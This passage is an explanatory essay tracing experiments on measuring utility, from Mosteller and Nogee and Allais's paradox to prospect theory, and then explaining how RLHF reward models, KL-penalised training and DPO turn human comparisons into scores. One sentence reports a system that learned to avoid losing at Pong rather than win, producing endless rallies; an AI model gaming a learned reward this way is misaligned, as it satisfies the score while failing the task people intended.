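In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that the theory makes predictions. Moscati illustrates this with a person who finds $600 for certain as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of $1,000 and a 40% chance of $500. If $500 has a utility of 0 and $1,000 a utility of 1, $600 has a utility of 0.6. If he also finds $1,000 for certain as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of $10,000 and an 80% chance of $500, $10,000 has a utility of 5. The theory then predicts that he will be indifferent between $600 for certain and a gamble with a 12% chance of $10,000 and an 88% chance of $500, because 0.12 × 5 = 0.6. If he prefers one to the other, he does not maximise expected utility.

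Frederick Mosteller, a friend of both men, ran a test with his student Philip Nogee. Becker (1964) calls it perhaps the first laboratory measurement of utility. Mosteller and Nogee held the sessions at Harvard between February and May 1949 and reported the results in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). According to Moscati, they recruited ten Harvard undergraduates and five men from the Massachusetts National Guard. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) report in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* that fourteen finished, nine of them students.

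At the start of a session, each player received a dollar to gamble with. The experimenters showed him a card with a hand of poker dice, such as 66431, and the prize for beating it with a roll of five dice. He also knew the odds, and could either refuse the bet or play and risk losing 5 cents. The prizes ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07.

Mosteller and Nogee set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents at −1. For each hand they varied the prize until they found the amount *x* at which the player accepted the bet half the time, and they treated him as indifferent at that point. They took this definition from Thurstone's work on comparative judgment, because players did not choose as consistently as the axioms require. If *p* is the probability of winning, indifference means that

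*p·u(x) − (1 − p) = 0*, and so *u(x) = (1 − p)/p*.

A hand that he would beat one time in three therefore shows which prize has a utility of 2 for him, and a hand he would beat one time in six shows which prize has a utility of 5. The experimenters used seven hands, with utilities from 0.5 to 101, and joined the points with straight lines.

They drew a curve for every player except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students' curves tended to flatten, as Bernoulli would have expected, while the guardsmen's tended to get steeper. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that the students insisted on fair odds, but the guardsmen would accept worse ones.

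The experimenters then used these curves to predict whether each player would accept more complicated bets, in which he could win one prize by beating the weaker of two hands and another by beating both. They admitted that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped", but thought their general direction was right. Davidson and colleagues found the results hard to assess because the article did not specify the predictions exactly. They noted that for choices between two gambles, the predictions were only slightly better than those based on expected winnings in money.

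They also objected that the experiment could not separate utility from belief. Suppose a player has one chance in three of beating a hand and accepts the bet half the time when the prize is 12 cents. If he valued every cent equally and weighted the chances correctly, he would be indifferent at 10 cents. Mosteller and Nogee would conclude that 12 cents has a utility of 2 for him, although it is 2.4 times the 5-cent stake. But his choice would also fit if he valued every cent equally and treated his chance of winning as 5 in 17, or about 29%.

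Another problem was that almost every choice was between gambling and not gambling. A player who enjoyed rolling dice would accept more bets, and his curve would then overstate how much he wanted the prizes.

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel based their own 1954 experiment on Ramsey's method. They needed an event that people would treat as an even chance, so they used a die with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three. Most of the choices they gave their 19 students were between two gambles, so that any pleasure in gambling would largely cancel out. They set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and of winning 6 cents at 1, looked for amounts with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5, and tested whether further choices agreed with this equal spacing. They concluded that utility could be measured on an interval scale for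 some individuals under suitable conditions.

### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais led the opposition to expected utility at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Its defenders there included Friedman, Savage and Samuelson. His best-known objection, published in 1953, consists of two choices with prizes in millions of francs.

| Option | Chances |
|---|---|
| A | 100 for certain |
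| B | 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100, 1% chance of nothing |
| C | 11% chance of 100, 89% chance of nothing |
| D | 10% chance of 500, 90% chance of nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because they would rather not risk losing a certain fortune. Many of the same people choose D over C, because 10% and 11% are nearly the same and 500 is much more than 100. No utility function can represent both choices. If she prefers A to B, then

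*u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0)*.

Subtracting 0.89·*u*(100) from both sides gives

*0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0)*.

If she prefers D to C, then

*0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0)*.

Subtracting 0.89·*u*(0) from both sides gives

*0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100)*,

which is the reverse of the earlier result. No assumption about how quickly utility rises with money can remove the contradiction, since the utilities could be any numbers at all.

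Her choices violate the independence condition. Let *Q* be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 500 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A gives an 11% chance of 100 and B gives an 11% chance of *Q*, and both give 100 the other 89% of the time. C gives an 11% chance of 100 and D gives an 11% chance of *Q*, and both give nothing the other 89% of the time. Independence therefore requires her to prefer A to B exactly when she prefers 100 to *Q*, and to prefer C to D in exactly the same case.

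Savage admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that he too had been inclined to choose A and D. He then imagined the options as lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets. He used dollars, but the argument is the same with Allais's francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

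If one of the last 89 tickets comes up, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. So only the first eleven tickets can matter, and on those the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Savage decided that he preferred 100 for certain on those eleven tickets, changed his second choice from D to C, and concluded that he had corrected a mistake.

His argument shows what independence requires, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the other tickets matter. Ticket 1 leaves her with nothing under both B and D, but under B she has also given up a guaranteed fortune and may expect to regret it for years. Her choices would fit the theory if we counted "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome with a lower utility than plain "nothing". But if we may always add such outcomes after seeing what a person chose, no choice could count against independence, just as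 redescribing the options could rescue any circular preference.

Savage was defending a claim about how people should choose, and a reasonable person might still disagree with him. Expected utility was harder to defend as a description of how people do choose. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory*, credits Allais with much of the growing awareness that people's considered judgments often violate its basic assumptions.

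### Prospect theory

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published a set of hypothetical choices that showed the same pattern with smaller sums. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, and 3,000 was roughly a family's monthly income. Of the participants, 80% preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with every probability divided by four, so switching preference between them violates independence.

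They also presented the second choice in two stages. In the first stage, participants had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing. Otherwise, they would receive either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but they had to choose before the game began. The final probabilities were again 25% for 3,000 and 20% for 4,000, yet 78% of participants now chose 3,000. Participants seem to have ignored the stage that both options shared, as Savage recommended. Their preferences depended on how the experimenters described the gamble, which expected utility also rules out.

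Prospect theory, the account that Kahneman and Tversky proposed, changes Bernoulli's formula in two ways. It replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight *π(p)*, and it replaces the utility of a person's wealth with the value *v* of a gain or loss. A simple gamble that pays *x* with probability *p* and *y* with probability *q* is then worth

*π(p)·v(x) + π(q)·v(y)*.

Certainty has a weight of 1 and impossibility a weight of 0, but the weights in between don't match the probabilities. Small probabilities tend to get too much weight and larger ones too little, so the weights of two complementary chances can add up to less than 1. Allais's pattern follows if *π*(0.11) + *π*(0.89) is below 1. In choosing A over B, a person gives more weight to the last 11 percentage points, which turn an 89% chance into a certainty, than to an 11% chance on its own.

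The evidence for the other change came from a pair of problems. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choosing between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. They asked a second group to imagine receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84% took the certain option, but in the second only 31% did. People evidently judged the options as gains or losses relative to the amount they had just been given, whereas Bernoulli had counted only their final wealth. In prospect theory the value curve flattens as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains.

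These choices were hypothetical, but they create a problem for the standard gamble as a way to measure utility. Suppose each extra pound is worth the same to a man, but he gives an even chance a weight of 0.42 instead of 0.5. He will find £42 for certain as good as an even chance of £100. The standard gamble then assigns £42 a utility of 0.5, so his utility curve appears to flatten when it is actually a straight line.

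### Strength of desire, or a code for choices

Even if a person satisfied all four conditions, it would be unclear what her utilities measured. Two friends might both prefer a concert to a film and the film to an evening at home, and both say that the film would improve on the evening at home as much as the concert would improve on the film. One friend would exchange the film for a gamble with a 50% chance of the concert and otherwise an evening at home, while the other would want the chance of the concert to be 80%. The standard gamble gives the film a utility of 0.5 for the first friend and 0.8 for the second.

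Bentham and Edgeworth would have wanted to know how much each friend would enjoy the film. On one interpretation, the standard gamble measures something similar, and the second friend wants the film more, relative to the concert, than she realises. On the other, she wants it exactly as much as she reports but is more cautious, and the 0.8 combines her desire with her caution. If *v* is the strength of her desire and *u = f(v)* is her utility, her choices between gambles reveal *u*, but not whether *f* is a straight line, as it must be for *u* to measure desire.

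Both sides could find support in von Neumann and Morgenstern. In one of their examples, a man prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. If he would rather have coffee than an even chance of tea or milk, they thought it plausible to conclude that he prefers coffee to milk more strongly than he prefers tea to coffee. Yet they wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". They wondered whether their axioms excluded people who enjoy taking a chance for its own sake, and concluded that such enjoyment could not be described without contradiction at this level of the theory.

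In their textbook *Games and Decisions*, Luce and Raiffa (1957) call it a common fallacy to infer a stronger preference from a larger gap in utility. On this view, the preferences come first, and the theorist chooses numbers to fit them. The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* likewise states that this kind of utility is cardinal only for lotteries.

Someone who thinks the numbers do measure desire can reply that caution is not separate from desire. If the second friend dreads the wait for the result or would regret losing the film, those feelings belong in the description of the outcomes. Once they are included, it is hard to see what could make her refuse an even chance except how much she wants each outcome. Allais disagreed. He thought that people's desires have strengths that don't depend on risk, and that it is reasonable to consider the spread of the possible results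 as well as their average. Settling the dispute would require a measure of desire that doesn't use gambles, and the main candidate is to ask people, which ordinalists had tried to avoid. The dispute also affects Harsanyi's argument for adding different people's utilities, because it used utilities derived from gambles.

The guardsmen's utility curves got steeper as the sums of money grew. If the curves measure desire, each extra cent pleased the men more than the one before. But the men may instead have liked gambling. Mosteller and Nogee could use the curves to predict the men's next bets, though imperfectly, without knowing which explanation was right.

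## How a reward function is learned from human comparisons

AI developers measure people's preferences by showing them pairs of answers from a language model and asking which is better, rather than by offering them gambles. They turn the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then use the scores as von Neumann and Morgenstern used utilities, and train the language model to maximize its expected score.

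### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a user asks a language model for a note thanking a neighbour who fed her cat. The developer has the model write two notes, and a person paid to judge answers, called a labeller, picks the better one. The developer records the request, the chosen note and the rejected note.

Thurstone could give each of his 19 crimes its own score because his students had compared every pair. A language model can write far more answers than anyone could read, so developers fit a neural network to the comparisons they have. This network, called a reward model, takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. To build it, developers usually copy a language model and replace its last part, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score. Once fitted to enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no labeller has seen, though those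 scores may be wrong.

To fit the network, they compute a loss for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(*r_chosen* − *r_rejected*), where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)).

The function σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a labeller will choose an answer that scores *d* points higher than the other. The loss is therefore small when the network gave a high probability to the answer the labeller chose.

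| Chosen answer's lead | Probability given to the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 88% | 0.13 |
| 0 points | 50% | 0.69 |
| −2 points | 12% | 2.13 |

A computer then makes many small changes to the network's parameters, each of which tends to lower the total loss. This is maximum likelihood again, except that one network's parameters now determine all the scores.

As in any Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores stays finite when labellers disagree. If three labellers in four prefer note A to note B, the total loss over their judgments is lowest when A scores log 3, or about 1.10 points, higher than B. When only one labeller has judged a pair, the gap depends on how people judged similar pairs.

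The zero point of the reward scores is arbitrary, as in other Bradley–Terry scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one could even add a different number to the scores for each request without changing the predicted preferences. Labellers only compare answers to the same request, never a note with a recipe, so if a note scores 2 and a recipe scores 1, that doesn't show that the note is the better answer.

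### Training for a high score

In the last stage, the language model answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each request, they try to maximise

expected score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, and π(*y*) is the probability after training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted to, and without a penalty the language model might give the same high-scoring answer every time.

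The best possible result has a simple form. Let

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. If we solve this for *r* and put the result into the objective, the objective becomes

β log *Z* − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

Training can't change *Z*. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when its two arguments are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. The best policy, or rule for choosing what to do, therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β).

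Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write note A or note B, and three in four labellers prefer A, so A's reward is higher than B's by log 3. The best policy is then exp(log 3 / β), or 3^(1/β), times as likely to write A as B.

| β | Odds of writing A rather than B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 59,049 to 1 |

With β at 1, the model writes the two notes in the same proportion as the labellers preferred them. With β at 0.1, it almost never writes B, although a quarter of the labellers preferred B. The starting probabilities matter too. If B had been 99 times as likely as A before training, then with β at 0.5 B would still be 11 times as likely as A, but with β at 0.1 A would be about 600 times as likely as B.

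The gaps between the scores therefore matter as well as their order. Suppose three equally likely answers score 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy gives the first answer 67% of the time. If the scores were 4, 1 and 0, the ranking would be the same, but the best policy would give the first answer 94% of the time. Pareto could number his indifference curves however he liked as long as he kept their order, but a developer who did that with these scores could change the best policy. The policy stays the same if she adds the same number to all three scores, or doubles both the scores and β. Training thus uses the scores for each request as an interval scale.

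Training also treats the scores as utilities for gambles. Leaving the penalty aside, a model that always writes an ordinary note scoring 1 does better than one that is equally likely to write a delightful note scoring 3 or a rude one scoring −2, because the second averages only 0.5. Labellers might agree with that ranking, but they chose only between single notes. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, they would have been asked what chance of a rude note they would accept for a chance of a delightful one.

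Rafailov and colleagues used the formula for π\* to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving it for the score gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*. The last term is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), replaces *r* in the loss with β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) and adjusts the language model itself until the loss is low. In the example with β at 0.5, the loss is lowest when the model is nine times as likely to write A as B, because 0.5 × log 9 = log 3. When people compared summaries of forum posts, they preferred DPO's to those from standard reinforcement learning 58% of the time, though the largest models in these experiments had only 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more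 stable. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula and uses the size of score differences in the same way.

### Robots and video games (2017)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established this method with experiments that did not involve language. The paper was concerned with tasks such as scrambling an egg, for which it is hard to write down a good reward function. People may recognise the right behaviour in such tasks even if they can't define or demonstrate it. In the experiments, people also found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

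Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually answered within five seconds. They could choose a clip, call a tie or say that they couldn't tell. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "can't tell" answers, so the reward model never had to represent pairs that a person couldn't compare.

The network scored each moment of both clips, and the Bradley–Terry formula compared their total scores. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because someone may press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better.

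| Task | Comparisons | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Contractors for six, an author for two | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Substantial learning on most, but stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| A backflip by a simulated robot | 900 | Authors | Repeated backflips, after less than an hour of judging |

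The robotics tasks and the games already had reward functions, which the researchers hid from the system and used only to check the results. Each result with human judges came from a single run, so luck may have affected some of them. The researchers did not report how often the contractors agreed with each other, but suggested that inconsistency among them might explain why human judgments sometimes worked less well than computer-generated ones.

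The contractors' choices measured how well each clip followed the researchers' rule, rather than the contractors' own tastes. For one hopping robot, the researchers told them to prefer the clip in which it moved further to the right, and to consider its height only if the clips were roughly tied.

Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the system trained, because new behaviour can differ from anything in the earlier comparisons. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. They also rescaled the rewards to a fixed average and spread. This kept the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, but a lead of 1.10 points no longer meant a 3-to-1 preference during training.

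### InstructGPT (2022)

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors using a screening test that checked, among other things, whether candidates ranked answers as the researchers did. The contractors first wrote example answers, which the researchers used to train GPT-3 to follow instructions.

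For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties. Because a ranking can't be circular, a contractor who would have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in separate comparisons had no way to show it.

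These labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and whose judgments were not used in training, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Two people answering at random would agree half the time. A rate of 72.6% could mean that in every pair, about 84% of labellers favour the same answer. It could also mean that they all agree on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. The Bradley–Terry formula would give moderate gaps in reward between the two answers in the first case, and a mixture of huge gaps and none in the second.

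The researchers also split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by those four groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. They agreed with labellers about as often as labellers agreed with each other.

Before the last stage, the researchers shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. They then trained GPT-3 with β set to 0.02. Without an extra term that preserved the model's general abilities, the formula for the best policy would turn a 3-to-1 preference into odds of 3⁵⁰ to 1, or about 7 × 10²³ to 1. A real training run may end up far from that policy, but a β this small does little to prevent the model from giving the answer a modest majority prefers almost every time.

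Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and a second group of labellers, who had supplied no training data, preferred them at about the same rate. But what labellers counted as better depended on the researchers' instructions, which were to put helpfulness first when producing training data and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not with "human values" in general.

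### Where the word "reward" comes from

The labellers made comparisons and did not give rewards. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the term "reward" to research on animal behaviour by the psychologists Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner. Thorndike's law of effect holds that an animal tends to repeat actions that have satisfying results. Engineers began using the phrase "reinforcement learning" in the 1960s.

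The mathematics came from control theory, which deals with problems such as steering a machine while using as little energy as possible. In 1957 Richard Bellman published a way to plan a series of actions by working backwards. If chance plays no part, his equation is

*V*(*s*) = max [*r* + γ*V*(*s′*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s*, *r* is the immediate reward for an action, *s′* is the state it leads to, and the maximum is over all available actions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching its charger, and γ is 0.9. Its position is worth 10 when it is one step from the charger, 9 at two steps, and 8.1 at three. Discounting also keeps totals finite in a task that never ends. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100 if γ is 0.99, but the total grows without limit if γ is 1.

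Bentham also gave less weight to more distant pleasures, but Lambert and colleagues describe discounting as part of reinforcement learning and don't trace it to him.

Christiano and colleagues discounted rewards when they trained their systems but not when they fitted the reward model. They noted that leaving out discounting treats people as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. In a 25-step Atari clip, a point at the end therefore counted as much as one at the start when they fitted the reward model to people's choices, but 21% less when they trained the system. In InstructGPT, each answer received one score and the episode then ended, so there were no later rewards to discount, and Ouyang and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1. A problem of this kind needs little of Bellman's method for weighing the present against the future.

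RLHF still maximises a single number. Many researchers in reinforcement learning accept the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of one numerical reward. Lambert and colleagues point to work on its limits when the reward depends only on the current state and action. For example, if a robot should visit the kitchen exactly once, entering is right the first time and wrong the second, but the state and action are the same both times, so the reward is too. Adding a record of past visits to the state solves this. A reward model that scores whole answers largely avoids the problem, but it still reduces everything people care about in an answer to one number.

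Lambert and colleagues' main point is that the meaning of "reward" changed. Earlier engineers could usually say what success was, such as winning at backgammon or using the least energy, and wrote a reward function to match. In RLHF, the reward is an estimate of which answer people would choose, and there may be no independent standard for checking it.

### Checkable rewards, rubrics and AI judges in 2026

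Comparisons are no longer the only source of rewards for language models. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as "just one piece of post-training", the steps that make a language model useful after it has learned to predict text. He thinks comparisons mainly influence style and other preferences that are hard to put into numbers, such as whether an answer to someone panicking about a presentation sounds warm or curt.

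For mathematics and programming, developers can use checkable rewards, which Lambert calls the newest of the main methods. A program might earn 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. That number measures correctness, so developers don't need labellers or the Bradley–Terry formula to produce it, but they can't use it to judge whether a thank-you note is too formal.

Where there is nothing to check, another language model can judge the answers. It can compare two answers, as a labeller does, or score one answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that particular request. A rubric for the note might give two points for mentioning the cat and one for staying under fifty words. A person or another model still has to set those point values. The judge's verdicts also depend on its training, which may have included human comparisons.

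Lambert considers RLHF far more established than training on checkable rewards, and hard to replace where performance matters most. He notes that large companies often don't publish their leading research, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each kind of reward contributes to a given model.

### Ten inherited assumptions

Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF researchers adopted ideas from several fields without checking that those ideas still applied. They use "assumptions" to mean premises accepted in an academic literature and "presumptions" to mean common practices.

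| Claim | Where they place it |
|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | |
| People have preferences and goals | Aristotle's *Topics* |
| All of these can be measured | The *Port-Royal Logic*, Bentham, Ramsey |
| A higher reward means better behaviour | Animal psychology and reinforcement learning |
| Problems of maximising reward have a best solution | Bellman's control theory |
| *Presumptions* | |
| Finite data are enough to find it | Successes in games and robotics |
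| Changes in people's preferences don't undermine the reward function | The use of utility theory |
| Comparisons of pairs are an adequate basis for human values | The collection of comparisons |
| One model can represent many people | The fitting of reward models |
| The model contains only preferences from the comparison data | The fitting of reward models |
| Training draws on everyone's preferences evenly | Reinforcement learning on language |

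(They also print the loss with the two scores reversed, so that lowering it would make the network favour rejected answers.)

The method needs only weaker forms of some claims in the table. A developer has to assume that scores can predict choices between answers, which is a much weaker assumption than that all human goals can be measured. A best solution exists, and for answers of limited length the formula for π\* describes it exactly. It is much less certain that an answer with a higher score is better, or that several people's choices belong in one set of scores.

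### Which older works the RLHF papers used

Lambert and colleagues mark some links in their timeline as the continuous development of a technique and others as motivations or conceptual connections, so they don't claim that RLHF's developers drew directly on everything in it. Citations help to distinguish the two kinds of link.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their formula follows the Bradley–Terry model for paired comparisons and is a special case of a choice rule from Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard. They compared the scores to Arpad Elo's chess ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings also predicts who will win. They credited machine-learning papers from 2012 and 2014 for the overall approach of fitting a reward function to people's preferences and then maximising it. They did not cite the *Port-Royal Logic*, Bentham, Thurstone, Ramsey, or von Neumann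 and Morgenstern.

Ouyang and colleagues cited none of these older works, not even Bradley and Terry, whose formula they used. They followed earlier OpenAI projects on language and credited the general method to Christiano and colleagues. The formula reached them indirectly, so the older works could have influenced them without being cited. Rafailov and colleagues named the Bradley–Terry model again and showed that DPO also works with the Plackett–Luce model, which gives the probability of a complete ranking.

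The link to von Neumann and Morgenstern is harder to establish. Lambert and colleagues write that, in theory, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem justifies building a reward function. But the theorem applies to people whose choices between gambles satisfy certain conditions, and RLHF labellers don't choose between gambles. The practice of maximising an expected total may have passed from utility theory into reinforcement learning and from there into RLHF. Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues document that route in their papers, and both groups take reward maximisation as given.

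Lambert and colleagues also claim that Ramsey's essay, which they date to 1931, was the first quantitative application of the ideas in the *Port-Royal Logic* and Bentham. On the plainest reading, this is wrong. In 1738 Bernoulli, whom they don't cite, calculated the wealth below which insurance is worth buying for a merchant. The *Logic* itself calculated that players in a lottery lose a tenth of their stake on average.

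Ramsey has a narrower claim to priority, for explaining how to find one person's utilities and degrees of belief from her choices between bets. Bernoulli had assumed the same utility curve for everyone. Ramsey never tried his method on anyone, though, and by the time his essay appeared, Frisch had already published estimates based on actual purchases.

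## What a reward model assumes about one person's judgments

Suppose a developer hires one labeller and wants a language model to please only her. Her preferences don't have to be combined with anyone else's, but the reward model still depends on assumptions about how she judges. Because it gives each answer a single number, it can't represent circular preferences. It also relies on the assumptions that she judges the answers themselves and not their layout, that her wavering is a sign of weak preference, and that she will want next year what she chose today. Earlier attempts to measure preference relied on the same assumptions, and researchers have recently tested most of them on the kind of data that developers use.

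### One number for each answer

Bentham assumed that all pleasures could be combined into one total, and Mill replied that some pleasures are worth more than any quantity of others. A reward model relies on Bentham's assumption, because its last layer reduces all the network's information about an answer to a single score.

For ranking answers, this assumes less than it seems to, because scores can fit any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set, even one like Mill's. Suppose the labeller rates warmth from 0 to 10 and always prefers an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, however warm the inaccurate one is. We can score each answer by taking its warmth rating and adding 11 if it is accurate. The coldest accurate answer then scores 11 and the warmest inaccurate one scores 10, which matches her ranking.

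The scores can go wrong when training averages them. A language model whose answers are all accurate, with a warmth of 5, averages 16 points. A model that raises its warmth to 7 but gets one answer in ten wrong averages 16.9, so training would favour it. The labeller never agreed to trade accuracy for warmth at that rate. Her ranking would have fitted equally well if an accurate answer had earned 1,000 points rather than 11, and training would then have favoured the first model.

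Some researchers keep several scores for each answer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, a language model had written one answer with access to facts about the person and the other without. The researchers compared the answers on about a dozen features, such as length and unwarranted personal assumptions, and fitted a weight to each feature. The weighted sum predicted 72.8% of 291 clear preferences, against about 59% for existing reward models. The weights make it easier to see what the score rewards, but the score is still one number. Huang, Li and colleagues make the same point in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) about earlier reward models with several scores, which combine them before reaching a decision.

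Another approach replaces the score with a probability for each possible rating. This distinguishes between two answers that both average 5 out of 9 when one is plainly mediocre and the other is equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 9. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines the chance that one answer beats another as the chance that a rating drawn from the first answer's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's. The Bradley–Terry formula is the special case in which every distribution is continuous and has the Gumbel shape that McFadden used, with a fixed spread. The best version of the new method averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for the best rival. But on PPE-P, a benchmark of human votes, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model from DeepSeek scored 68.3%, higher than any version of the new method.

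People can also explain their verdicts in writing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that AI judges choose the right answer for reasons that don't match a human critic's, at rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a smaller model. The verdict alone can't reveal this, because a judge that guesses is right half the time. Judges learned to predict preferences better when the researchers also rewarded them for matching the critic's main points.

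### Circular preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated transitivity as a condition that a person's preferences might fail, but a reward model's scores always satisfy it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent circular preferences. In that paper, circular preferences come from pooling people who disagree. The paper assumes that no individual's preferences are circular, but Tversky's experiment with gambles suggested that some people's are.

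Even when a person's preferences don't run in a circle, a single set of scores may not fit their choices. A reward model uses the difference between two answers' scores to represent the log odds of each choice, the logarithm of the odds that the labeller picks one answer over the other. Around any loop of comparisons these differences cancel, since (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0. Scores can therefore fit the choices exactly if, and only if, the log odds add up to zero around every loop, a condition Xing (2026) gives in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*.

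Consider a labeller who makes these choices, which follow Xing's example.

| Choice | How often she makes it | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 0.4 |
| B over C | 88% | 2.0 |
| A over C | 60% | 0.4 |

Her preferences are not circular, because A beats B and C, and B beats C. But no three scores fit them, because the differences from A to B to C and back to A would have to sum to zero, and here they sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) makes the same distinction, noting that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive.

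A developer would fit scores anyway. If the labeller compares each pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons, B wins 128 and C wins 52. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their total wins, so it gives B a score of about 1.10, A 0.99 and C 0. The reward model favours B, although the labeller usually prefers A to B. Collecting more of the same comparisons would not correct this error.

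Xing looked for this pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the total squared log odds unexplained, compared with 31% in the three-answer example. If some set of scores were correct, chance would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time. No single loop stood out, and the result weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Part of the mismatch may also come from pooling votes by many people who asked different questions.

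Other evidence suggests that circles matter little in practice for such data. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), formulas that allow circles "gain almost nothing" when they predict new Arena votes. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined comparisons of AI systems that generate text, images and video. In each of the three datasets, one system beat every other, though only the image generators could be fully ranked.

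None of these figures measures how often one person's choices form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same person repeatedly about every pair among several answers, as Tversky did with gambles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports how often AI judges' choices form circles, with rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

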